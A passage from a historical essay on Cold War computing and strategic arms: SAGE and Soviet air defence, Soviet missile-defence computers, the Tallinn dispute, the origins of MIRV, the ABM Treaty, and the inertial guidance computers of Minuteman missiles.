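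That would have mattered less if SAGE could still have stopped bombers. But its centres stood above ground and had not been hardened (strengthened to survive a nearby nuclear explosion). Soviet ICBMs could destroy them hours before the bombers arrived, leaving nobody to direct the fighters. Lepingwell explains that the size of the computers made it difficult to put them underground. Earnest recalled that MIT had recommended doing so anyway, but Pentagon officials refused because of the expense. He added that the Air Force put many of the centres on its own bomber bases, so an attack on the bombers would also destroy the air defences.

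The Air Force was building replacements for SAGE while it finished the system. It had a manual back-up working in 1962, and in 1963 it began to install the Back-Up Interceptor Control system (BUIC), which used smaller underground centres near the main radars. That year it also closed the SAGE centres at Grand Forks, North Dakota, after three and a half years of operation, and at Minot, in the same state, after less than two.

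It is also doubtful that SAGE would have worked against bombers alone. In Earnest's first week, a radar specialist told him that the system shut down if the enemy jammed its radars. Earnest became disillusioned with SAGE, which may colour his account, but Edwards also judged that the system was easy to jam and that the Air Force fudged many of the tests.

### What the Soviet Union fielded

The Soviet Union faced far more enemy bombers than the United States did, and it had built an enormous air defence before any SAGE centre opened. The CIA's *Air Defense of the Sino-Soviet Bloc, 1955-1960* (1955) estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies had about 900,000 men in air defence and 14,600 fighters. The Soviet Union was also getting anti-aircraft missiles. Military Review's *1000 targets in one salvo S-25 ("BERKUT") (SA-1 Guild)*, an article on a website for military enthusiasts, traces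 these missiles to a decree of August 1950 and connects the decree with the American build-up of B-36 and B-50 bombers. According to the article, Stalin added to the decree that he must have a missile within a year.

By 1961, American intelligence agencies believed the Soviets had automated part of this defence. Their joint estimate that July, the U.S. State Department's *Sino-Soviet Air Defense Capabilities Through Mid-1966* (1961), reported that the most important recent advance in Soviet air-defence control was the arrival of "semiautomatic systems with data-handling equipment". The Soviets now guided some interceptors by data link, and the agencies thought missile units probably had similar systems. They expected the new equipment to shorten reaction times and make the defences harder to overwhelm. The Soviets had also merged their air defence districts, cutting the number from about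 21 to 16 and giving each commander a larger area. But many fighter units still depended on poor voice radio, and most of the better-equipped ones were on the western approaches.

It is less clear how closely this equipment resembled SAGE. "Semiautomatic" could describe a network of large digital computers, or much simpler devices that passed radar plots between posts. Earnest recalled Air Force intelligence claiming that the Soviets were building a system like SAGE. He regarded the claim as propaganda and said the system "never materialized". Edwards had found only one source on Soviet air defence, which gave him the impression that the system was extremely decentralised, with everyone shooting at whatever came in. These accounts are consistent with the 1961 estimate if the Soviets automated individual districts and sectors without building anything on SAGE's scale.

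Barskiy and Revich write in *Вычислительная техника и программирование в ЦНИИ 45 Министерства обороны (1960-1990)*, a history of computing at a Soviet Defence Ministry institute, that from the second half of the 1950s the main customers for high-performance computers were the builders of systems for missile defence, attack warning and tracking objects in space. The officers who directed fighters against bombers may therefore have had to use less powerful ones.

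### What Soviet officers wrote about SAGE

To trace the Soviet reaction to American air defence, Lepingwell read Soviet military journals from the mid-1960s to 1984 and about half a dozen books. He compared what they said about it with what Soviet officers said about their own air defence in *Military Thought*, a restricted journal of the General Staff. In almost twenty years of *Vestnik PVO*, the journal of the Soviet Air Defence Forces, a separate armed service, he found only 12 articles and six short notes mainly about American continental air defence. He found no discussion of it in the main journal of the Soviet Air Force, whose bombers would have had to get past it.

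The fullest account of SAGE was a 1966 book by G. D. Krysenko, who presented it as a model of a modern control system and said its principles would be useful in other fields. He described its computers, consoles and communications accurately and at length. He also wrote that it could not stop ICBMs, needed a large staff, did not show operators everything they needed, and was unwieldy, unreliable and easy to destroy. American critics had already made similar criticisms.

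Colonel G. B. Zabelok reviewed the book harshly in *Vestnik PVO* the next year. He wrote that outlying units would lose much of their effectiveness if an attack cut them off from the centre, and that American specialists expected the whole defence to destroy no more than 20 per cent of the attacking bombers. He complained that Krysenko had dealt only with strategic bombers and ballistic missiles, although the capitalists also planned to deliver nuclear weapons with tactical and carrier aircraft. That complaint makes little sense in a review of American defences, because American carriers threatened the Soviet Union. Lepingwell concluded that Zabelok expected a book on SAGE to be useful for Soviet air defence.

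Soviet writers judged control systems mainly by how much time they saved. A. N. Romanov and G. A. Frolov, in a book of 1971 that used SAGE as its example, expressed this as a sum:

T(control) = t(processing) + t(decision) + t(transmission) + t(action)

The first term is the time to process the radar signals, the second the time to understand the situation and choose a response, and the third the time to send out the orders. The last is the time that fighters or missiles take to get ready and carry out the orders. Automation shortens the first three. Against a bomber that covers 15 kilometres a minute, cutting two minutes from them lets the defenders meet it 30 kilometres farther from its target. The same method appeared in a book on missile fire control and in the official handbook for air defence officers, so Lepingwell thought it was standard.

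None of the Soviet publications Lepingwell read mentioned that American air defence was in decline. They described SAGE and its successors as capable systems that the Americans kept improving. In 1971 G. V. Zimin, a general who headed the Air Defence Forces' academy, discussed the F-106X interceptor at some length, although the Americans had cancelled it in 1968. Lepingwell suggests that a service seeking money for air defence had little to gain by reporting that the Americans no longer thought it important. He also notes that Soviet writers relied on the Western military and trade press, which tended to be optimistic about new weapons.

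### Copying SAGE or answering the bombers

Lepingwell judged it "quite possible, and even likely" that the Soviet Union had emulated SAGE, meaning that it had built a system modelled on the American one. Soviet interest in SAGE was strong, and by the early to mid-1960s Soviet industry was making computers roughly comparable to those in the SAGE centres. In 1973 Marshal P. F. Batitskiy, who commanded the Air Defence Forces, reported in *Military Thought* that all levels of the service were adopting automated control systems. But Lepingwell had no public evidence that the Soviet Union even had a centralised automated network, and he called the idea conjecture.

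He thought a Soviet system like SAGE might have appeared around the time of Krysenko's book, but the 1961 estimate puts semi-automatic equipment in service at least five years earlier. Soviet engineers must have begun designing it before most of the SAGE centres opened. They could have taken the general idea from American publications or spies, but could not have learned much from SAGE in operation.

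Another difficulty is that some Soviet accounts of SAGE may have described Soviet ideas instead. In a 1976 book, Zimin described four modes of American air defence: control from a single command post, control from regional centres, restored central control, and independent action by each unit. Lepingwell found no Western document that mentioned these modes, but Soviet officers writing about their own forces constantly discussed restoring control after a nuclear strike. Colonel Ye. Kalugin argued in 1968 for central control with local commanders able to take over if they lost contact, and Colonel N. Svetlishin wanted to move units around the country during a war. If Zimin was describing Soviet ideas under an American label, the resemblance between his SAGE and the Soviet system is not evidence that the Soviets copied SAGE. Lepingwell is inconsistent on whether Soviet authors used Western systems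 as a screen for discussing their own. He writes in his chapter on control systems that the evidence seems to support the idea, but in his conclusion he answers with "a qualified no".

The case for emulation is stronger for airborne radar. Around 1970 the Soviets deployed the Tu-126, an aircraft with a large radar for detecting bombers over the sea. The American EC-121 had been doing that job for years, and Soviet publications had covered it extensively. But the Soviet Union had long northern coasts to watch and would have needed a similar aircraft anyway.

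The Soviet Union could also have responded with a countermeasure, a system built to defeat SAGE instead of matching it. Lepingwell found no Soviet article on how to get past American air defences, but this is not surprising, because Soviet journals did not discuss the tactics of their own strategic bombers. ICBMs did make SAGE obsolete, but the Soviets were already launching large rockets before the first SAGE centre opened, so the working system cannot have been why they built the rockets.

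American bombers explain much more of what the Soviets did than SAGE does. The 1961 estimate describes the missile sites around Moscow as a defence against mass raids of the kind expected in the late 1940s, and the next missile, the SA-2, as an answer to small numbers of aircraft with nuclear weapons. A third missile, for low-flying targets, was on its way. Each type matched a change in the way Americans might attack. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1965) also concluded that the Soviets were responding to the aircraft, missiles and satellites they could see or foresee. The bombers are also the most likely reason that Soviet officers wanted quick control systems, though SAGE may have influenced how they built them.

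The decline of American air defence helps to separate the two explanations. Between the mid-1960s and the end of 1973, the US Air Force cut its regular interceptor squadrons from 65 to six. The Soviet Union went on introducing new interceptors and automating their control, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been trying to match American air defence. Over the same period, American bombers were getting missiles they could fire at Soviet air-defence sites from a distance.

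## Missile-defence computers and the move to multiple warheads

No air defence of the early 1950s could have stopped a ballistic missile. A group of Soviet marshals, headed by the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, said so in a letter to the Party's Central Committee and asked for work on a defence to begin. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes the letter in his chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Defense* (2013). The United States had no ICBMs in service until the end of the decade, but the marshals could see from their own country's missile programme that such weapons were coming. A Defence Ministry institute had been studying the problem since the late 1940s, and in December 1953 the government responded to the letter by ordering work on ways to counter long-range missiles. In August 1956 it decided to build a test model, System A,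 at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, with Grigory Kisunko as chief designer.

### How System A hit a warhead

An interceptor has to reach the same point as the warhead at the same moment. System A's search radar had a range of about 1,200 kilometres, a distance that an ICBM warhead covers in under three minutes. In that time the defenders have to complete the same steps as against a bomber, from detecting the target to steering the interceptor. The computer has to keep correcting its calculations, because the first radar readings contain errors and the interceptor never flies exactly as planned. The timing is tightest at the end. A warhead moving at seven kilometres a second travels 70 metres in a hundredth of a second, so a small delay in setting off the interceptor's explosive can make it miss.

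Once the search radar had found a target, three precise radars took over. They stood at the corners of a triangle with sides of about 150 kilometres, and each measured its distance to the target. Together, the three distances were enough to fix the target's position. According to HFUnderground, a wiki for radio hobbyists, each precise radar could follow the target and the interceptor at once.

The readings went by radio link to the M-40, the computer built by Sergei Lebedev's institute. It calculated both paths, aimed the radars and sent steering commands to the interceptor. The next readings then showed the interceptor's change of course. At its top speed of 40,000 operations a second, the M-40 could do 400 operations while an ICBM warhead travelled 70 metres. Its main memory held 4,096 words of 36 bits, about 18 kilobytes, and a magnetic drum held another 6,000 words. The Russian Virtual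 Computer Museum credits the M-40 as the first machine to exchange data with outside equipment while it went on calculating, which was useful because the readings arrived continuously.

The interceptor, the V-1000, had two stages and a range of 300 kilometres. O'Connor (2009), in *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, describes its warhead as 16,000 tungsten-carbide balls packed in TNT. On a command from the ground, it burst into a disc of fragments, so the guidance did not have to be exact. The first successful interception, in November 1960, used no live warhead. On 4 March 1961 a V-1000 with a live warhead destroyed the warhead of an R-12, which had a shorter range than an ICBM and was therefore slower. O'Connor counts 11 successful interceptions in the whole test series.

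The United States made its first successful test interception in 1962. A Zeus missile launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific carried no nuclear weapon, but it passed close enough to an ICBM warhead that a nuclear explosion would have destroyed the warhead. The Soviet test achieved more, though against an easier target. Neither test resembled a war, because the defenders faced one missile on a range they had prepared for it.

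Soviet leaders soon made the achievement public. In 1960 they were still saying that nobody could stop a ballistic missile. According to a CIA list of their statements, Nikita Khrushchev first claimed success in September 1961, when he told a *New York Times* journalist that he was very satisfied with the people who had produced the means of fighting such missiles.

### The defence of Moscow

Kisunko's next system, the A-35, was to protect Moscow. In discussions of the design in 1959 and 1960, the Defence Ministry's representatives complained that it was complicated and would not achieve much. The complete system would stop up to 18 warheads, sending as many as eight interceptors at each incoming missile, and would need three precise radars for every target. By early 1965 the designers had simplified it to 16 launch complexes, each with eight interceptors to destroy one missile. Even if everything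 worked, the system would need 128 interceptors to stop 16 missiles. The new interceptor, the A-350, carried a nuclear warhead, so it did not have to pass as close to its target as the V-1000.

The Soviet Union built half of this. The A-35 began operating in 1974 with 64 interceptors at four sites. Its eight complexes could nominally stop eight missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) similarly gives the design aim as six to eight ICBMs. But in a secret 1985 memo, which Podvig translated in *Very modest expectations* (2012), Soviet officials said an upgraded version could intercept only "a single ballistic missile from some directions". Podvig thinks they probably meant a single warhead. They expected its successor, the A-135, to stop one or two ICBMs.

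The worst difficulty was telling warheads from decoys. Outside the atmosphere a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the two can look alike on radar. In November 1965 the Soviet Defence Council considered Aurora, a design for a nationwide system to stop up to 300 warheads, but declined to approve it because of its cost and because the designers had not dealt properly with decoys. In 1967 a commission reviewed all the proposed systems and found that none had solved the problem. In 1968 the government still ordered work on a nationwide defence to continue, but by 1970 another review had concluded that such a defence was impossible.

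The growing number of American missiles also weakened the case for Soviet missile defence. At the end of 1960 the United States had about 70 ballistic missiles able to reach Soviet territory. Five years later it had 800 Minuteman ICBMs and some 380 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union therefore built less missile defence than its designers wanted, one of its better-documented responses to American strategic weapons.

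Soviet engineers also learned about decoys from their own tests. In 1961 they tried inflatable decoys, radar-absorbing coatings and a jammer against System A. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, retells Kisunko's account that his operators picked out the decoys and worked around the jammer. Kisunko had designed System A, so he was not a neutral witness.

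### Decoys first

American work on getting past missile defences began before the Soviet Union had any. *MIRV* (Buchonnet, 1976), a declassified history written inside the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the first proposals for decoys to 1955 and for multiple warheads to 1957. In April 1960 a U-2 spy plane photographed two large radars under construction at Sary Shagan. In October 1961 a nuclear explosion high above the region reflected the radars' signals to American listening posts beyond the Soviet border.

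The American effort sped up that year. The President's science advisers warned that after 1963 the ability of American missiles to get through would "not be sufficiently assured". The Navy ordered a package of decoys, jammers and chaff (pieces of metal that fill a radar screen with false echoes). In March 1962 General Bernard Schriever, who had built up the Air Force's ICBM programme, was still complaining about a lack of urgency, and in 1963 the Pentagon put the work under a single programme. CSIS links the acceleration to new intelligence about Soviet missile defence. The Soviet programme probably explains why the Americans hurried, though they would have studied decoys without it.

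Some of the intelligence was less alarming. In August 1962 CIA analysts read an article on missile defence from the top-secret edition of *Military Thought*. In *Preliminary Comments on an Article from the TOP SECRET Version* (1962), they noted that the Soviets apparently preferred to intercept warheads above 130,000 feet (40 kilometres). At that height a defender cannot rely on the air to separate decoy balloons from warheads, because the balloons slow down and burn up only as they enter the atmosphere, while warheads keep going. The analysts found no sign of how the Soviets meant to deal with decoys.

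Good decoys took a long time to develop. By 1967 the Titan II was the only Air Force missile with dedicated decoys, and in tests the Minuteman's chaff did not fully hide the warhead. American planners also had no way to check whether a decoy would fool a Soviet radar, whereas a real warhead did not need to.

### The Tallinn mystery

On 18 July 1964 an American satellite returned film of two missile sites under construction, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets, north of Moscow. Analysts had never seen the layout, and the pictures showed no missiles. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* uses declassified intelligence papers to reconstruct the argument that followed. In a joint estimate that December, American intelligence agencies gave "persuasive reasons" for linking the sites to missile defence but called any judgement premature.

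The interceptors around Moscow were too few to worry American planners for long. But the Soviet Union eventually built the Tallinn system at more than 100 sites with at least 18 launchers each, or over 1,800 in all. If each site could stop even a few warheads, the system might have threatened the American deterrent.

The agencies disagreed about this for years. In its 1965 estimate, the CIA described the construction in the north-west as probably a long-range anti-aircraft system, and expected the Moscow defence to begin working in 1968, several years before it did. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Tallinn system was more likely a missile defence. In February 1966 a photograph seemed to support them. It showed a missile with a cluster of boosters and no wings, which suggested a very fast weapon meant for space. The next year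 the CIA concluded that a shadow had misled the analysts and that the missile did have wings, which are useless outside the atmosphere. The agency also pointed to the system's old-fashioned radars and lack of storage for nuclear warheads.

One CIA officer noticed how well each service's opinion suited its interests. The Army, which would operate an American missile defence, took the Soviet one seriously. The Air Force, which would need new missiles to get through it, saw the greatest threat. The Navy, whose submarines could fire from directions the Soviet sites did not face, saw almost none. But the Air Force also had to make sure its warheads reached their targets, so its worry could have been sincere. The last objections disappeared from the estimates in 1971.

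The system turned out to be the S-200, an anti-aircraft missile. Manteuffel suggests that the Soviets may have designed it against the B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that the United States had already cancelled. If so, American planners were alarmed by a defence against an aircraft that never entered service. Manteuffel concludes that the S-200 could not intercept ballistic missiles, but O'Connor writes that the Soviets tested it against ballistic targets in 1973 and accepted a nuclear-armed version for national missile defence in 1975. Even if O'Connor is right, the S-200 gained this role about a decade after the Americans had chosen their response.

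### One missile, several targets

That response was MIRV. The Navy already had a simpler idea for its Polaris A-3 missile, dropping several warheads around a single target. MIRV sends each warhead to its own target, using a small final stage, usually called the bus, that carries an engine, a guidance computer and the warheads.

After the main engines shut down, the bus coasts through space. The computer tracks its position and velocity with onboard instruments, and calculates the velocity at which an unpowered object would fall on the first target. The bus fires its engine until it reaches that velocity, turns the warhead to the right angle and releases it. It then moves away, adjusts its velocity slightly for the second target, releases the next warhead, and repeats the process until none are left. Small changes are enough because they have a long time to take effect. On a flight of 10,000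 kilometres, an extra metre per second carries a warhead roughly six kilometres farther, so 20 metres per second moves the point of impact by about 120 kilometres. The fuel on the bus limits how far apart the targets can be.

Much of this came from the space programme. In 1960 a rocket stage called Able-Star released several satellites from one platform, and the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* describes Able-Star and the later Transtage as the direct ancestors of the bus. Buchonnet writes that the idea of MIRV took shape in 1962. The weapons laboratories had also learned to make small thermonuclear warheads. The Minuteman could lift very little, so in 1966 the Air Force decided to enlarge its third stage, which led to the Minuteman III.

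Work on decoys led towards multiple warheads too. Engineers found that placing decoys and chaff precisely enough to hide a warhead well also required a manoeuvring bus. Decoys were bulky, and a missile that had to carry a bus and a heavy load anyway might as well carry real warheads. One participant described MIRV as "almost like putting a weapon inside of a decoy". A government study called Pen-X recommended MIRV in 1965, with chaff and other aids in a supporting role.

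Putting several warheads on each missile can overwhelm a missile defence. Suppose that 100 missiles with one warhead each attack a country with 100 interceptors, and that every interceptor destroys a warhead. No warheads get through. If the same 100 missiles carry ten warheads each, the interceptors still destroy 100, and 900 arrive. The table adds two assumptions less favourable to the defence.

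| How the 100 interceptors perform | Warheads that get through: 100 missiles with one each | Warheads that get through: 100 missiles with ten each |
|---|---|---|
| Every interceptor destroys a warhead | 0 | 900 |
| Half of the interceptors destroy a warhead | 50 | 950 |
| The defence needs eight interceptors for each warhead, as in the A-35 plan | 88 | 988 |

To stop every warhead again in the first case, the defender needs 900 more interceptors, along with radars and computers able to guide 1,000 of them within minutes. The attacker needs no new silos. But each missile's ten warheads are smaller than the one they replace, and all ten are lost if an enemy destroys the missile before launch.

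As the bottom row shows, a defence like the A-35 would let most of an attack through with or without MIRV. In 1968 a Senate subcommittee that strongly favoured buying more weapons agreed that the United States could defeat the Moscow system without MIRV. As an answer to Soviet defences, MIRV therefore made sense mainly as insurance against Tallinn or something the Soviets might build later.

### The same problem on the American side

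American designers of missile defences faced the same problem of numbers. The Pentagon selected the Army's Nike-Zeus for development in 1958, two years before the photographs of Sary Shagan, so the choice was not a response to them. Nike-Zeus used radars that turned mechanically to follow their targets, and critics argued that a few missiles or decoys could overwhelm it. President Kennedy decided in 1961 not to deploy it.

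In 1963 the Army replaced Nike-Zeus with Nike-X. The new system had phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can switch between many targets almost instantly if a computer can keep up. It also had two interceptors. The long-range Spartan carried a five-megaton warhead for use in space. The very fast Sprint was launched after the atmosphere had stripped away the decoys, so it had only seconds to reach the incoming warhead.

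The light defence that Robert McNamara announced in September 1967, later named Sentinel and officially directed at China, used this technology. The first plans called for 480 Spartans and 220 Sprints at 17 or more sites. In 1968 the Soviet Union had 829 ICBMs of its two newest types, so it could have overwhelmed the 700 interceptors even if each missile carried one warhead and every interceptor worked.

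Many of the sites were near big cities, whose residents objected. In 1969 President Nixon turned the plan into Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos and bomber bases, and the Senate approved it by 51 votes to 50. The Army completed one site, at Grand Forks in North Dakota, which opened on 1 October 1975. Congress ordered it closed within months.

### Two explanations of MIRV

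The best-known explanation of such programmes is action and reaction, which McNamara described in the speech that announced the light defence. In the passages that Arms Control Wonk (2014) reprinted, he counted even "realistically potential actions" among the causes of a reaction. This broader definition strengthens his explanation, because it covers American reactions to a Soviet defence that did not yet exist. MIRV fits this version fairly well. The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government on weapons, later recalled that McNamara wanted MIRV because the Soviets might one day build a missile defence, and extra warheads would counter it more reliably than decoys.

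In the same speech, McNamara gave a different explanation, which had nothing to do with the enemy. He described a "mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry", in which a weapon that works attracts pressure to buy far more of it than is prudent. He also assured his audience that American forces had devices to ensure they would get past Soviet defences, although most of the Minuteman force did not have them yet.

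The political scientist Ted Greenwood developed the rival account in a 1975 book on how the decision was made. He attributed MIRV largely to technical opportunity and to the interests of the armed services and officials who wanted it, and saw uncertainty about Soviet plans as one influence among several. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study that draws on Greenwood's research, goes further and argues that the main motive was the wish to hit more targets.

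Its main evidence is testimony to Congress. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, said that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and had conceived MIRV to cover them. They realised later that it would work equally well against a missile defence. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, told a senator who wanted to link MIRV to the Moscow system that he would like to agree but could not, because Congress had been paying for the research before anyone knew that the Soviets were deploying a defence there.

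Laird's dates are not conclusive, because the United States had known about the work at Sary Shagan since 1960, before it first saw the Moscow interceptor in a parade on 7 November 1964. Money spent on MIRV before the parade could have been a response to that earlier evidence. Foster's testimony is harder to dismiss, because he described a shortage of missiles that would have existed even if the Soviets had never built a radar.

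An influential group in the Air Force preferred large warheads and was reluctant to split the Minuteman's load among several smaller ones. Others feared that MIRV would be an excuse for buying fewer missiles. Manteuffel argues that the Tallinn photographs overcame this resistance, because a large Soviet defence meant that the Air Force could have both the missiles and the extra warheads. MIRV also helped McNamara respond to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were demanding more ICBMs and an American missile defence. He could offer more warheads on existing missiles instead of more ICBMs, and point out that such warheads would easily defeat a missile defence.

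The timing fits both accounts. In the budget review of autumn 1964, a few months after the Tallinn photographs, the Pentagon decided to develop MIRV for the Minuteman, and in November it told the Navy to include it in the missile that became Poseidon. Buchonnet, however, puts the Minuteman decision in mid-1964, which would be about when the film came back or even before. By either date, the concept was two years old. Buchonnet concluded that the need for more warheads and the need to get past defences were each sufficient on their own to justify MIRV. He also warned that most of the evidence about how opinions and interests shaped the decision had never been written down.

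Soviet missile defence probably made the decision easier and the programme faster, since the first MIRV flight tests took place in August 1968, less than four years later. The United States would probably still have built MIRV if the Soviets had built no defences, because officials kept finding new reasons for it. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, lists four: cheap coverage of more Soviet targets, a hedge against Soviet defences, a point to use in the domestic argument over an American defence, and a bargaining chip in negotiations.

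### A treaty about defences

In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptor launchers each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. In the Carnegie Endowment volume, George Lewis attributes the treaty to a shared belief that an effective defence was out of reach and that trying to build one could set off a race between offence and defence. Podvig puts more weight on the failure of missile-defence efforts, since Moscow had already decided to leave the A-35 incomplete and both governments had given up on defending the whole country. He agrees that firm limits helped to restrain offensive weapons, because neither side had to guess how large the other's defence might become.

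The treaty did not cover MIRV because it dealt with defences, and the agreement on offensive weapons signed with it limited launchers but not warheads. The United States had started deploying Minuteman III in June 1970 and Poseidon in 1971, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV. American officials argued that the Soviets would never accept a ban that left them behind. Garwin recalled that the government did not really consider giving MIRV up. A ban would also have been hard to check, since a satellite can count silos but cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

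After 1972, MIRV had lost most of its purpose as a countermeasure, but the United States kept deploying it. Poseidon eventually gave the submarine fleet more than 5,000 warheads, about 50 for every interceptor the Soviet Union was allowed to keep after 1974. A planner's worry that the Soviets might break the treaty would have justified far fewer warheads. The rest make more sense as a way to cover military targets, including hardened missile silos.

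The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBMs with MIRV (the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19) in 1975 and its first such submarine missiles in 1978. Buchonnet wrote his history partly because he was puzzled that the Soviets did this when neither the United States nor China had a large missile defence to overcome. The deployments are less puzzling if development began in the late 1960s, as Podvig indicates. The United States was then planning missile defences, first Sentinel and then Safeguard, and a cautious Soviet planner would have prepared for them.

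Emulation is at least as plausible. The Americans had shown that MIRV worked, and a country without it would have had far fewer warheads under equal limits on launchers. The Soviets may also have wanted to cover more targets, as the US Air Force did. None of the three explanations is based on a published Soviet decision paper. The dates do rule out that the Soviets added warheads to beat a working American defence, because the United States had only the Grand Forks site when the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 entered service, and by early 1976 it had none.

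## Guidance computers, accuracy and the fear of a first strike

MIRV gave both countries enough warheads to aim at each other's missile silos. But silos are reinforced underground shafts, and a warhead has to land very close to destroy one. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, a warhead that lands 300 metres from its target is off by three parts in 100,000. Missiles became this accurate because engineers built better instruments for measuring motion and computers small enough to fit on board. The United States achieved this accuracy first. Yet by the late 1970s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy their ICBMs, while Soviet planners worried about the threat American accuracy posed to theirs.

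### How inertial guidance works

A missile with inertial guidance calculates its position by measuring its own acceleration, so it needs no outside signals that an enemy could jam. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) describes the Minuteman's system, which used a small platform that always pointed the same way. The platform sat in pivoting frames called gimbals and carried gyroscopes, spinning wheels that tend to keep their axes fixed. If the missile turned and the platform began to turn with it, the gyroscopes detected the change and motors moved the gimbals to cancel it.

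Three accelerometers, mounted at right angles on the platform, measured acceleration in three fixed directions. The computer added up these readings over time to get the missile's velocity. For example, accelerating at 30 metres per second squared for ten seconds adds 300 metres per second. It then added up the velocities to get the missile's position. Both steps are called integration. Accelerometers do not register gravity, so the computer calculated its effect separately. It compared the results with the planned path, turned the engine nozzles to correct any difference, and cut off the thrust when the missile had the velocity that would carry the warhead to its target.

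The three main stages of a Minuteman burned for only 180 seconds of a roughly 35-minute flight. Each extra metre per second of velocity adds six kilometres of error, so landing within 200 metres, about the accuracy of the Minuteman III, requires a velocity correct to about three centimetres per second.

Friction makes gyroscopes drift, so the Minuteman's gyroscopes spun on a thin layer of hydrogen instead of ball bearings. When a gyroscope stopped, the gas layer disappeared and the parts rubbed together, so the Air Force kept the guidance system running all the time. Since the missile also used solid fuel, which doesn't have to be loaded before launch, crews could launch it in under a minute.

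The platform also had to point in the right direction at launch. Over 10,000 kilometres, an error of a sixtieth of a degree moves the impact point sideways by nearly two kilometres. To aim a Minuteman I, surveyors took a bearing on the North Star from concrete markers outside the silo, carried the angle underground with their instruments, and turned the whole missile towards its target. On the Minuteman II, a mirror on the platform turned instead, and a gyrocompass, which finds north from the Earth's rotation, checked the result.

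### Computers that fit in a missile

The Minuteman I entered service in 1962 with a computer called the D-17B. It was shaped like half a cylinder, 74 centimetres across, and sat just inside the missile's skin. It processed numbers one bit at a time to save parts, and could do at most 12,800 additions a second, less than a third of the top speed of the Soviet M-40. Its only memory was a magnetic disk that held 2,727 words, or about eight kilobytes.

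For the Minuteman II, the Air Force's contractor Autonetics used integrated circuits, which put several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Early integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the parts they replaced, but they were small and used little power. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, Texas Instruments won a contract that year to design 22 custom circuits for the missile. The museum's catalogue entry for a case of these chips gives the number as 13, perhaps because the original contract covered only some of them.

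The new computer, the D-37, still worked one bit at a time and was hardly faster than its predecessor. But it was much smaller, which increased the missile's range, and it took over testing and monitoring that ground equipment had done. The Air Force had fitted one version to the first 60 missiles before it realised that radiation from nuclear explosions threatened the computer, and it then developed a hardened model. The Minuteman III's version held 14,137 words, and memory was still so short that programmers dropped features to save 47 words.

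By 1965 Minuteman was buying more integrated circuits than any other programme, including the Apollo moon project. Its large orders and strict standards pushed manufacturers to make the chips more reliably. In this case the arms race advanced computing, whether or not better computers also made it worse.

Soviet ICBMs of the 1960s relied mainly on simpler analogue devices. The first to use digital computers were the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which the Soviet Union began developing in 1969 and 1970. The first ten SS-18s entered service in 1974 and the other two types in 1975 (some accounts date all three to 1975), about twelve years after the Minuteman I. The Soviet Union probably switched because of MIRV, since the bus carrying the warheads needs a new velocity for each target. Soviet designers may also have had Minuteman in mind, but they would have needed the computers anyway.

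The new missiles were more accurate, but not by as much as Americans thought. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives Soviet figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. In these figures, the CEP was 960 metres for a single-warhead missile introduced in 1971 and 650 to 700 metres for the first versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19.

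### The chance of destroying a silo

Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a certain distance, the lethal radius (LR). If the misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance P that one warhead destroys the silo is

P = 1 - 0.5^((LR/CEP)^2)

The part after the minus sign is the chance that the warhead lands outside the lethal radius. When the lethal radius equals the CEP, this chance is one half, by the definition of CEP. When the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is four and the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent.

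A lethal radius of 300 metres is roughly right for a 400-kiloton warhead against a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), the strength Podvig assumed for American silos. At a CEP of 300 metres, P is 50 per cent, and at 150 metres it is about 94 per cent. To get the same result with a 300-metre CEP, an attacker would have to double the lethal radius. Because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, that would take eight times the yield, or 3.2 megatons. Greater accuracy therefore allowed warheads small enough for one missile to carry several to do what had once required very large ones.

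Accurate guidance combined with MIRV, which puts several independently targeted warheads on one missile, allowed a single missile to threaten several silos. An attacker with single-warhead missiles who aims two at each silo, in case one fails, uses two missiles for every one he destroys. A missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten five silos. If those silos also contain missiles with several warheads, both sides have a reason to fire first in a crisis, because the side that waits may lose a large part of its force to a small part of the enemy's.

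Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described the general danger in a 1961 book on arms control. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the arms talks of the 1980s, they wanted agreements that favoured weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack, and limits on missile accuracy would have served that aim. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons did nearly the opposite, because it capped the number of targets but let the number of warheads aimed at them grow, a problem Schelling himself recognised.

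### The window of vulnerability

By the mid-1970s the United States had finished deploying its MIRVed Minuteman III missiles and had about 2,200 warheads on ICBMs. The Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. In 1974 American intelligence projections for Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s ranged from around 7,000 to 14,000. The SS-18, which was much bigger than any American missile and carried up to ten warheads, worried the Americans most.

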